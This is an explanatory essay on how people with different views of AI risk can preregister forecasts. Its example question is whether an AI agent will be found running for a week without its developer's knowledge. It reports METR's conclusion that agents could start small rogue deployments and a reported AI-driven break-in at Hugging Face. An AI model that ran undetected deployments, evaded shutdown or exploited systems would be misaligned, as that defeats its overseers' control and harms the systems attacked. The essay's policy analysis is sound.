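After an event, each side can find a reason why it fits what they already believed. This is harder if they wrote down beforehand what would change their minds. Scientists do a version of this, called preregistration, when they publish their predictions and methods before collecting data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) used preregistration in two studies with 6,181 people to test three rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence.

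Suppose a concerned expert and a sceptic agree on a question: by the end of 2027, will an outside tester find that an AI agent has run for a week on computers without its developer's knowledge? They each write down their estimate of the chance of catastrophe now and what it would be after either answer:

| | Estimate now | Chance of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
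| Concerned expert | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

To be consistent, the average of the last two columns, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal the present estimate. Someone who would become more worried after a yes must therefore become less worried after a no, so the concerned expert can't treat a discovery as alarming and its absence as meaningless. The sceptic has promised to raise her estimate more than fivefold if the discovery is made, so she can't dismiss it afterwards.

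The question needs careful wording. In May 2026, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very hard to shut down. That comes close to the crux from the 2023 project, and people could argue for years about whether it is close enough to count as a yes. The two sides should therefore also name someone they both trust to decide.

OpenAI's own safety rules defined a "critical" cybersecurity ability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. They committed the company to halting development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Platformer reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, AI safety experts thought a model had reached this level because it had exploited at least one unknown flaw. Whether that amounted to "many" systems was open to argument,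 and OpenAI, which had to decide if the definition was met, didn't answer Platformer's question.

A legislature could write a clearer rule and give the decision to an outside body. For example, it could require companies to stop giving agents internet access during tests if investigators confirmed two more break-ins within a year. People with very different forecasts might vote for such a rule, because those who expect more break-ins would get a safeguard when it was needed, and those who don't would expect the rule never to take effect.
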